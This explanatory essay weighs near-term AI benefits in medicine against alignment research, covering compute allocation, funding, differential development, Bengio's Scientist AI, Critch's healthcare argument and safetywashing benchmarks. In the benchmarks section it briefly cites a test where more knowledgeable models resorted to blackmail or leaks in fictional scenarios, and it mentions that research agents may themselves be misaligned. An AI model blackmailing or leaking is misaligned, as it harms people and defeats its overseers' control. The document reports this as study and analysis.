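The table shows some of the results. Every alternative to full speed costs customers the same 11.5% of services.

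| How the laboratory divides its computing power | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, more safety work early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Customers pay, twelve stages | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |
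| Capability research pays, constant shares, customers can't use freed chips | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

The timing of safety research makes a large difference. Doing more of it early and less later lowers the probability to 51%, compared with 57.7% for a constant share that leaves customers equally worse off. Most of the danger comes late, so knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of it. Computing power is also less valuable to customers early on, because the models they would run are still weaker.

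### What the fall from 75% to 51% depends on

These figures describe a scenario, not the real danger or what a real policy would achieve. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that the risk would fall from 75% to 40%. He interpreted this fall as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. On that assumption, a year of safety research with 5% of the laboratory's computing power removes nearly two thirds of all later hazard.

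This is far more optimistic than the earlier assumption, itself fairly hopeful, that the whole field removes a tenth of the risk. In the model, the best of the policies paid for by customers roughly halves the total hazard, whatever the starting risk. A 25% probability at full speed falls to 14%, and a 5% probability falls to 2.6%. If safety research works less well than this, the fall would be smaller.

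Who should give up computing power depends less on the size of the danger, but it does depend on the share that capability research already uses. If that share is above 63.5%, taking chips from capability research delays progress so little that it should give some up, regardless of what customers could do with them later. Gan gets the same threshold whether the risk at full speed is 75% or 5%.

Real companies are on both sides of that line. The estimates Gan collected put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. At that share, extra computing power for safety should come from capability research. But the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety work,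 so Anthropic's research share might be below 64%.

Safety research currently gets a small share of computing power. Gan cites a week in 2026 when it used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. A laboratory can thus quickly move chips into or out of alignment work.

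### Whether patients lose when safety gets more chips

Gan's model treats all "customers'" computing power alike, whether they are hospitals, biologists or people who make funny videos. A real laboratory could protect the most valuable uses. Even if it didn't, many medical uses would still be worth a higher price. If a chip shortage doubled the cost of the tool in the Kenyan clinics, patients would still save more on antibiotics than the tool cost.

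Competition for computing power is even less of a problem for narrow AI systems, which need little of it. In drug research, diverting some computing power to alignment would delay few treatments as long as laboratories have more hypotheses than they can test.

Alignment research and frontier capability research compete more directly for computing power than for people or money. Moving computing power to alignment takes little away from near-term work on medicine and the environment, provided that the laboratory doesn't limit its customers' use without regard to what they use it for.

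### Whether AI agents make chips scarcer than people

Gan's model contains no human researchers. Progress depends on computing power and on how good the laboratory's own AI systems are at research. This is a simplification, but it describes where research may be heading. Much of AI research is software engineering, as Gan notes in his companion paper, and a laboratory whose agents can write code and run experiments can expand a project by adding chips instead of hiring people.

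At $425,000 a year, an alignment researcher costs about $1,160 a day. Once the AI agents she directs use more than $1,160 of computing power a day, a field with plenty of willing researchers could still lack the means to employ them usefully.

Alignment will probably remain short of good researchers for longer than capability research. An AI agent trying to improve a model at mathematics can check its results against problems with known answers. A model's honesty is much harder to score, as Google's accidental penalty showed. The agents doing the research might also be misaligned, so people would need a way to check their work.

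Doubling the computing power of both fields may therefore help capability research more. If so, more chips can only partly make up for a lack of alignment researchers, and the field can be short of both at once. The agents could also reduce competition between alignment and medicine for people, because a medical team that loses a programmer can use them to replace much of her coding, while a hospital would find it harder to replace a trial nurse.

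### Money that moves and money that doesn't

Funders classify their grants differently, so totals for health AI, climate AI and alignment are hard to compare, but individual commitments give some idea of the scale. Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in a single round. In 2022, the NIH announced $130 million over four years for Bridge2AI, which prepares health data for use with AI. In 2024, the Bezos Earth Fund committed up to $100 million to AI projects for climate and nature.

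Alignment also attracts sums of this size. LawZero's government funding of up to C$300 million is larger than the NIH programme. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, supports the safety nonprofit Redwood Research with a $36 million grant (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Companies probably spend more on alignment than philanthropists do, but they rarely publish the amount.

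Most of this money would not switch between the aims. People who invest in Isomorphic want a profit, and without the company they would have bought other shares instead of donating to LawZero. Congress sets the NIH's legal purpose and budget, so the agency can't simply spend its health money on alignment. An AI company can move money between its own safety and capability teams, but that is a choice between alignment and general capability research.

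Philanthropists have the most freedom to choose between causes. Coefficient Giving funds both global health and AI safety, so the two compete for the money it gives each year, although the health projects that go unfunded as a result may have nothing to do with AI.

### The OpenAI Foundation, one budget for both aims

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is an unusually clear case because it funds both disease research and protection against the dangers of AI. It has initially committed a combined $25 billion to two programmes, one for life sciences and curing diseases and the other for what it calls AI resilience. It has not announced a fixed amount for either.

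AI resilience is broader than alignment. The foundation describes it as practical technical work to maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks, which could include defences against misuse as well as research on AI systems themselves. A large sum for resilience might therefore include little for alignment.

The foundation is spending a very small share of its wealth. At the end of 2025 its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, making the foundation the largest US charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a *New York Times* report on the foundation's tax filing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the stake into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The foundation gave away about $41 million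 in 2025, or 0.025% of the stake's value.

Its giving has since grown quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in disease research, AI resilience, help with AI's effects on jobs, and community programmes. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. At that pace, committing $25 billion would take almost 17 years, even if every grant went to the two main programmes.

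Some of the health money pays for data, which medical AI lacks. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific data that any researcher can use. One project will measure how small molecules spread through the body, in the hope that fewer drugs will fail in trials. Another will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs, so that later teams can learn from the failures. The University of North Carolina will receive $40 million (ABC7 Los Angeles, *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research*, 2026). Its scientists will measure which targets are present on the surface of tumours and how strongly patients' immune systems react to them, which could make personalised cancer vaccines more effective.

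The OpenAI Foundation could instead use $40 million to pay about 94 alignment researchers for a year at $425,000 each. If its budget for the year is fixed, spending on the cancer patients competes with spending on alignment researchers. The budget also covers community grants. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million of these in October, for 163 local nonprofits.

But the OpenAI Foundation, with $167 billion, doesn't have to choose between two grants of $40 million. It isn't a private foundation, but if it were, US law would generally require it to pay out about 5% of its investment assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion. The limits on its spending are more likely to be the supply of good projects, the staff needed to assess them, and the need to turn shares into cash, since it started 2025 with only about $14 million on hand.

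### Both aims now depend on the same shares

Stan reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since filed to do so. This is a projection, and nobody has committed the money. If one per cent went to alignment, that would be $400 million a year, enough to pay about 940 researchers, nearly half as many as the field has now on the generous count.

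With that much money available, alignment would not need to take funds from health. It would run short of experienced researchers to supervise newcomers before it ran short of money. Money would then be a weak reason to expect the two aims to conflict, although some donors would still have to choose between them.

Because the new wealth is tied to AI companies' shares, funding for cures and for safety will fall together if those shares fall. As Stan points out, independent scrutiny of AI companies will also increasingly depend on their market value. A nonprofit that finds a serious danger in a model could lower the value of the shares that pay for its next grant. Government funding, such as LawZero receives, avoids some of this problem, though governments also want their AI industries to succeed.

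### Attention in a reader's mind and on a minister's desk

Critics often say that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Participants then reported how worried they were about various dangers.

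Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made survey participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whatever they had read, participants were much more worried about the immediate harms. Reported concern about one danger can therefore rise without reducing reported concern about another.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. But Hoes and Gilardi chose which headlines people saw, so their experiments could not show whether stories about extinction take limited newspaper space from other stories. Survey answers given minutes after reading a headline also don't show what someone will vote for or donate to a year later. And the complaint they tested concerns AI's present harms, whereas someone who works on cures might worry that talk of catastrophe makes people less willing to use medical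 AI.

Government time spent on one aim is unavailable for the other, which isn't true of public concern. A minister who spends an afternoon on loss of control of AI can't spend it on the rules for hospital software, and a legislature can pass only so many bills in a session. O'Donovan and colleagues meant this kind of attention when they asked policymakers to spend less time on speculative risks. The conflict is smaller when different officials handle each subject, as they usually do with medical devices, power grids and frontier models. It is greatest in a small ministry where the few people who understand AI have to deal with all three.

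## Research that serves both aims, and research wrongly said to

Some projects help both patients and safety, so the researchers working on them don't have to choose. A project counts as a joint product only if it advances each aim further than it would have advanced otherwise. Researchers have an obvious interest in describing their work this way, so their account of how the second benefit would come about is worth checking.

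### How one project can serve both aims

Some medical uses of AI have to wait until the models are safer. A hospital won't let a language model suggest doses if it sometimes makes them up. A reliable way to detect made-up answers would bring the tool to patients sooner, and may also help catch models that deceive people. But it would lower catastrophic risk only if it still worked on a model that was trying to avoid detection. A method that only makes the doses more accurate helps patients but isn't alignment research.

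A narrow system can also give people a benefit they would otherwise seek from a general one. Software that reads mammograms removes one reason to build a general AI doctor. The effect on risk is probably small, because companies that build general models have many other customers and won't slow down if they lose one medical use.

Near-term benefits can also make people less willing to gamble on unsafe superintelligence. People who live longer lose less by waiting for a safer version, and so do people who already have other things they hoped superintelligence would provide. This effect requires large benefits that many people notice, so a single project adds little to it.

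A project that really does serve both aims may still be the wrong choice. Suppose it does 40% as much for patients as the best purely medical project, and 40% as much for safety as the best alignment project. At least one of those specialised projects must then do more good overall than the joint one, however one weighs patients against safety. The joint project can be the best of the three only if the two percentages add up to more than 100.

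### Differential technological development

Nick Bostrom proposed a more general rule in 2002, which he called **differential technological development**. Since people can rarely stop a technology for good, they should try to change the order in which technologies arrive, slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues divided the technologies worth speeding up into three kinds. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the damage it can do, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk.

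A project's effect on risk depends on how much it speeds up safety research relative to capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contains a simple model in which a developer is safe only while the most capable system it knows how to make safe is more capable than any system it has built. Suppose a dangerous level of capability will arrive in 20 months, but researchers need 24 months to learn how to make it safe, which leaves a gap of four months. A project that saves the researchers three months and brings the dangerous level one month closer shrinks the gap to two months. If the same project brings that level four months closer, the gap grows to five.

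Slowing a technology down gives researchers more time for this kind of work. In the *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) model, waiting is especially valuable if harms become harder to fix once a technology is widely used. But a delay requires competitors to cooperate, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) acknowledges may be difficult. The paper also gives a reason not to delay forever. As alignment research runs into diminishing returns, each further year of waiting removes less risk, and eventually the chance that someone invents another dangerous technology in that year becomes the larger concern.

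A single researcher can follow the other half of the rule without anyone else's agreement, because she can choose what to speed up. Four kinds of work show how it applies.

**AI for pathogen detection** is the clearest case for speeding up. A laboratory can sequence the genetic material in a city's wastewater, and a model can pick out sequences that are spreading quickly or look unlike anything known. If infections double every five days, detecting the outbreak 15 days sooner means an eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. Earlier detection helps whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate, so the work brings a near-term benefit and also defends against catastrophic misuse. It does very little to reduce the risk of losing control over AI.

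**Weather forecasting** deserves support because it saves lives and harvests. It has almost no dangerous uses, which makes it a harmless technology under Bostrom's rule. But it also does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so it hardly counts as safety research.

**Protein structure prediction** is mostly a substitute for slow laboratory work or a more general AI system in drug research. Designing new proteins is more dangerous than predicting the shapes of natural ones, since a design tool can also serve harmful purposes. Most work on prediction should be sped up, while the most powerful design tools need safeguards first.

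**A general research agent** is the hardest to place because it speeds up both protective and dangerous work. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that AI has made progress on old mathematical problems by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidate solutions, which works because checking each one takes almost no effort. Much AI capability research is similar, since a program can score a new model within hours. Medical tests are slow, and safety is harder to measure, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes. A general research agent may therefore advance AI itself first, and medicine and alignment only later, which would be worrying. The rule favours delaying it unless its developers restrict it to protective work.

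### Whether cures need superintelligence

Many people who want to slow frontier AI say that patients would lose little. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 and Bengio signed, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It also acknowledged that AI tools could bring great gains in health and prosperity, so it assumes that people can have many of these gains without superintelligence.

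Emilia Javorsky, who works at the same institute, defended that assumption in her interview with the Center for Humane Technology. She lost her father to cancer more than a decade ago, and says that survival rates for his disease have hardly changed since. In her view, the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer gets its credibility from narrow tools, which scientists build for one problem at a time using carefully prepared data. One kind uses records of compounds that did or didn't harm people to predict whether a new compound will be toxic. Another helps surgeons judge during an operation whether they have removed the whole tumour.

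She also thinks waiting for superintelligence is itself harmful because it draws money away from work that could help patients now. She compares the more than $540 billion going into superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget, a ratio of 75 to 1. This comparison overstates the diversion because the data centres also serve ordinary customers, drug companies also spend large sums on cancer research, and most of the investors would never have donated to a cancer institute. Her better evidence is that venture funding for new biotechnology ideas is at a ten-year low, since those investors can choose between drug and AI companies, though high interest rates or disappointing drugs might explain the fall.

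The usual reply is that narrow tools have to be built one at a time, each with new data, while a general system speeds up all of science at once. A toxicity model can't design a trial. A general system can read the literature on a rare disease that no company would build a tool for, write software to analyse a small dataset and suggest an experiment. Claude's success at designing proteins shows that general systems can also do work that used to need specialised ones.

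This is a good argument for using general systems in medicine, but a weaker one for building superintelligence. Existing general models can do much of this work, and hospitals and laboratories are far from making full use of them. Over the next ten years, the need for trials and data will limit most treatments more than a lack of intelligence will. The claim that narrow or existing systems are enough is therefore well supported for near-term benefits, but nobody knows whether it is true for very ambitious goals, such as stopping ageing.

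Anyone who makes this reply has to count the system's breadth as a risk as well as a benefit, because a system that speeds up all of science at once also speeds up weapons research and the development of its own successors.

### Scientist AI, a general system without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and answers questions about it but doesn't try to change it. The paper treats agency as a combination of intelligence, the means to act and the pursuit of goals. A narrow system is safer because it has less intelligence, while Scientist AI would have plenty of general intelligence but few means to act and no goals of its own.

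Scientist AI has three proposed uses: helping scientists in fields such as healthcare, checking AI agents' actions before they are carried out, and helping researchers build more capable systems safely. The Gates Foundation has supported the work with a grant, and LawZero (2025) mentioned drug discovery as one possible application. If it works, Scientist AI would serve both aims unusually well, because the same system could suggest treatments and block dangerous agents.

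Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe in more detail how it should work:

1. Software sorts the training data into facts and claims. If a blogger writes that a drug works, the system records only that the blogger wrote it.
2. A predictor learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, including the statement that the drug works. It can explain the blogger's post by the drug's effects, or by the company that paid for the post.
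3. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people see it. A predictor that changed an election by forecasting the result would gain nothing from doing so.
4. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm in spite of the guardrail:

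P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training data about equally well. *C* is the most that training could multiply this share by accident. If one in a billion such predictors is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to carry out a complicated plan. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards such a plan.

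Both numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The proof doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, mistakes caused by too little data, or the safety of an agent built around the predictor. The software for sorting facts from claims isn't finished.

The main objection is that people could follow the system's advice and build the kind of AI it was meant to replace, even though the system itself would have no goal. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of asking it how to cure cancer. The answer might be a series of steps that includes building an AI agent to do the research. The guardrail should catch this if the predictor recognises the danger, and the proof assumes that it does.

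The same critic argues that a system which actively looks for information does better science than one that waits for questions. If so, companies will prefer agents. In his talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio named the commercial value of automating human tasks as one of the forces behind agents. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can help design experiments by estimating what each one would reveal. This reply is stronger in medicine than in software, because a system that can act by itself saves little time when an experiment takes months and people have to run it anyway.

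Bengio has also become less strict about agency. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he could have explained the idea better, and that it is more compatible with agents than he had suggested in his talks. An honest predictor would be part of such agents and would supervise their actions. This makes the plan more attractive to companies, but the proof does not cover this version of it.

### Andrew Critch's case for healthcare

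Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, began working on the control of AI in 2012. He thinks AI will probably destroy humanity, and he spends most of his working week on healthcare. He explains why in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024).

He was 80% confident that artificial general intelligence would arrive by the end of 2029, and put the chance that humanity survives its development at about 15%. He gave a 35% chance that humanity dies out because people lose control of one of the earliest such systems, and a 50% chance that people keep control at first but gradually hand the economy to machines, until pollution, resource exhaustion or war kills everyone. He called the second scenario "industrial dehumanization" and expected most of the danger to come between 2030 and 2040.

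His argument for working on healthcare has five steps:

1. Mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and a few other industries could together maintain a machine economy that doesn't need people as workers or customers.
2. Some people will help to bring this about because they accept that machines will replace humanity, or care more about their own goals. He expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate it.
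3. Alignment research won't stop them, because AI systems that obey such people would be doing what their users intend.
4. Industries that serve only people, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and well. If they grow along with AI, they can press governments for rules that protect people.
5. Healthcare is the best of these industries to work in, so he founded a company that uses AI to help patients get diagnoses and care.

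He gives several reasons for the last step. Better healthcare adds healthy years to people's lives. Caring for patients while respecting their consent is a practical test of what it means for AI to serve people. Medical progress in one country is less likely to alarm its rivals than progress in weapons or propaganda. Benefits from today's AI also reduce the temptation to take risks with superintelligence.

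He still works on the first danger for a day to a day and a half each week, but he thinks it has become much less neglected since 2012 and that he is good at spotting problems five or more years ahead. He would also find it rewarding to help patients even if humanity didn't survive.

His numbers support his choice more strongly than he points out. By his estimates, humanity has only a 23% chance (15 ÷ 65) of surviving the second danger if it survives the first. Removing a tenth of the loss-of-control risk would raise the overall chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points, because humanity would usually still die out later. Removing a tenth of the later risk would raise it by 5 points, six times as much.

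The result depends almost entirely on the 50% estimate. Someone who agrees with him about loss of control, but thinks survivors would face only a 5% risk from industrial dehumanization, gets the opposite answer. Cutting the first risk by a tenth then adds 3.3 points, while cutting the second by a tenth adds 0.3.

The first step of Critch's argument is possible, since machines that mine, build and transport could in principle keep going without human customers. But these industries now sell mainly to people or to firms that supply people, and he doesn't show why that demand should disappear in about a decade. His 50% is a personal forecast, ten times the median that the LEAP experts gave in 2026 for any AI catastrophe by 2100.

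The second step is weaker. He estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction, but he bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who weren't a random sample. The number of such people matters less than how much power they have, because even a small minority could do great damage if it controlled the leading companies or if competition forced everyone else to copy it.

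The third step is right, and people who work on alignment should take it seriously, because a perfectly obedient system carries out bad instructions as reliably as good ones.

Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth step. Healthcare already accounts for about 18% of the US economy and employs many lobbyists, so one more company adds very little political influence. Healthcare would also shrink if machines took over most jobs and people lost their incomes, unless governments or the machines' owners paid for it. A large healthcare industry may therefore be more a result of people's economic power than a cause of it. Laws on taxes, ownership or human involvement in companies would address the problem more directly, and Critch supports laws on human involvement. A health company that rents AI models from frontier developers also helps fund the race he fears. He acknowledges this, but thinks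 it would be too strict to give up the benefits for that reason.

The fifth step holds even if the others fail, because a company that improves diagnosis helps patients whether or not it protects the economy. Healthcare is a sensible choice for someone who shares his forecast and has his skills, and a good job for many others. But working in it is unlikely to lower catastrophic risk by much, and a researcher whose only aim was to lower that risk would probably choose something else.

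### Safety work that mainly raises capability

Critch's company would help patients even if his theory were wrong, but a project that claims to improve safety may not improve it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They investigated how often safety tests actually measure capability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and medical questions. From these they calculated a single capability score for each model, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed.

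| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people should prefer | 79% |
| Being confident only when correct | 20% |
| Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −88% |

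Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks had a high positive correlation with capability. A company can improve its scores on those tests by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. The improvement can be real, since more capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, but most of it would have come anyway, so the counterfactual effect of researchers who work on it is small. Researchers are needed more on the problems where the correlation was negative, because those get worse as models improve.

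Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons the confusion persists. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and applicants call their work safety research because funders pay for it.

They also conclude that the theory behind much alignment research is a poor guide to what is worth studying, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Their two tests of "alignment" measure whether people or AI judges like a chatbot's answers, and neither would reveal a hidden goal. They didn't cover research on the inner workings of models.

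Later work supports the general finding but complicates it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Several kinds of safety test, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. In one bias test, a model must say whether Maria or John is strong, knowing only that they often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong through prejudice or bad reasoning. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models did worse. Tests that used an AI judge also tended to correlate with each other, whatever they were meant to measure.

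Tests of agents have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Capability was strongly related to scores on this benchmark under some scoring methods and hardly related under others. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, models with more knowledge were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks.

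Safety research can still achieve something beyond what general capability gains bring. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than general improvements in capability would predict. A researcher can run a similar check on her own method by measuring the same model's safety and capability before and after applying it.

### When good safety research speeds up capability

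A method can improve safety and still speed the development of dangerous systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that developers can reuse advances in safety to make a system more suitable for release. Training on human feedback is the best-known example. Safety researchers helped develop it to teach AI what people want, and developers later used it to turn language models into chatbots that millions of people were willing to use. The training made the models safer in some ways, but it also attracted money and attention that sped up the AI race.

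Gan added such a spillover to his model of a laboratory's computing power, so that extra safety research also sped up capability research. Moving chips from serving customers to safety research, which raised safety's share to 14.5%, still lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58.7%. Without the spillover, almost the same policy lowered it to 57.7%. A modest spillover therefore makes little difference in his model, but only because he assumes that safety research works very well. If it works badly, the same spillover could cancel the gain.

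Alignment researchers mostly accept this trade. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, describes a survey of about 125 of them by the technology company AE Studio. Respondents generally disagreed with the statements that alignment research with "some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done" and that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals, although they expected their colleagues to agree with both. More than 60% also wanted to pause AI development or slow it dramatically, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

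These views are compatible if, as AE Studio suggests, respondents think capability research is moving so fast that their own work hardly adds to it. That may be true of most projects, but a few may add a great deal, as training on human feedback did. The answers are also weak evidence that the spillovers are harmless. Nearly all research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so even a very cautious person could reject the first statement. AE Studio also found its respondents through an online forum, and they were judging work they do for a living.

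### Biological tools with two uses

In biology, the benefit and the danger can come from the same ability. If a model gets better at predicting which mutations help a virus spread, it becomes more useful to both vaccine makers and attackers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses GPT-2, an early language model, to illustrate the general problem. GPT-2 looks safer than GPT-5 on some measures only because it isn't capable enough to help design a weapon.

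Removing the ability altogether would therefore do harm. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that suppressing such abilities broadly could hold back medicine, public health and research on defences. It recommends testing systems for dangerous abilities before release, limiting the most sensitive ones to users whose identity and purpose have been checked, and requiring a person to approve high-risk experiments. Companies that make genetic material should also screen their orders. No single safeguard has to be perfect if the others still work when it fails.

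Checking users before giving them access to a tool can preserve most of its benefit, because the benefit grows with the number of honest scientists who use it, while the danger depends mainly on whether one capable attacker gets hold of it. If 10,000 scientists each wait a week for approval, they lose about 200 working years in total. That delay would harm patients, but much less than a pandemic would. Nobody can add these checks once a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

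Such a tool serves both aims only if it helps defenders more than attackers, which depends on who gets access and on how quickly health services can act on what they learn. A biologist can also avoid much of the problem through her choice of project. For example, a faster test for infection helps doctors and public health officials but gives an attacker very little.

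## From the comparison to one researcher's choice

Estimates for a whole field can't tell one person what to do, because she has her own skills, promises and job offers. A capability researcher who suspects she is in the wrong job could put the argument for moving to alignment like this:

1. The risk of a catastrophe from AI is substantial.
2. My work on alignment would reduce it.
3. Someone else would do my present work without me.
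4. I can't serve both aims where I am.
5. No duty or value of mine outweighs all this.

So I should move to alignment.

The LEAP experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 is 5%, and the 2023 sceptics' is 0.12%. One more alignment researcher saves an expected 20 to 10,000 lives. Critch accepts that the risk is large but works mostly in healthcare, because he doubts that alignment would remove the biggest part of it. Most people who improve general models can't serve both aims in their current work, though a few have projects that advance both.

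If someone else would do her work, as the argument assumes, patients lose little when she leaves, but her departure also prevents little harm. So even if she thinks her capability work is dangerous, she can't count stopping it as a large benefit of moving. The case for moving has to rest on what she would add to alignment.

### Geoffrey Hinton's excuse

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) imagines a charity doctor, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. Her replacement would save nine, so her taking the job saves one extra life a week.

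Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, has used the same reasoning about his own career. When he left Google in 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Fogden (2023) reports in *If I Hadn’t Done It, Somebody Else Would Have*. In 2025, he estimated in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that without him AI might have arrived "a week or two" later.

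Even a week matters for a technology that affects everyone. If AI eventually prevents a million deaths a year, having it a week earlier saves about 19,000 people. It also gives alignment researchers a week less to prepare, which for a field of 2,000 people is a loss of 38 years of work, or nearly two 20-year careers. Hinton's estimate is only a guess, but if it is right, his career had an enormous effect, whether good or bad.

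His better defence, which doesn't depend on replacement, is that he expected AI to be mostly good for healthcare, education and much else. He told TMTPost that for this reason he feels no guilty regret, meaning regret for something he knew was wrong when he did it. He would do the same again in the same circumstances, but wishes he had "thought about safety earlier", according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). A researcher who starts today has already been warned about safety.

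### What happens after someone leaves

When a leading scientist dies, others take their place but may not do the same work. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Their collaborators published far less in those fields afterwards, while other scientists published 8.6% more on average. The extra papers were unusually likely to be highly cited and to come from people new to the field. The eminent scientists may have kept outsiders away, so the result is a poor guide to what happens when one engineer leaves a team of hundreds.

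In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours apologised for oversimplifying replaceability, which it had previously emphasised. An employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, or the next candidate may be much worse. Even if replacement halves a person's effect, half of a large benefit or harm is still large.

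The rejected candidate also goes on to do something else. Todd (2012) argues in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that one replacement sets off a chain of others. Suppose an alignment group hires Ana instead of Ben. Ben joins a second alignment group, which turns down Carla, and Carla goes to work on general models. The field has gained Ana and lost Carla, so Ana's effect depends on how she compares with Carla. If the second group had created an extra post for Ben, it could have hired Carla too, and the field would have grown by one.

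### The second candidate for an alignment post

A capability researcher who says that someone else would do her present job should ask whether the same is true of the job she wants. The MATS research fellowship had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme, made 120 offers and put 63 people on the waiting list (MATS, 2026). In earlier years, the information in applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The best people on the waiting list may therefore be as good as many of those who got in.

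According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), many such fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026. That is about the size of the whole alignment field by the generous estimate, although some fellows will leave for other work. The field lacks senior people who can supervise the fellows.

If the second candidate would do 90% as much in the post and would leave the field without it, the person hired adds only a tenth of a researcher. Her estimated effect falls from 20 to 10,000 lives down to 2 to 1,000. An experienced researcher who can supervise five newcomers may add more than one ordinary researcher would, because the field can then take on people it would otherwise turn away.

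### Speed, quality and complicity

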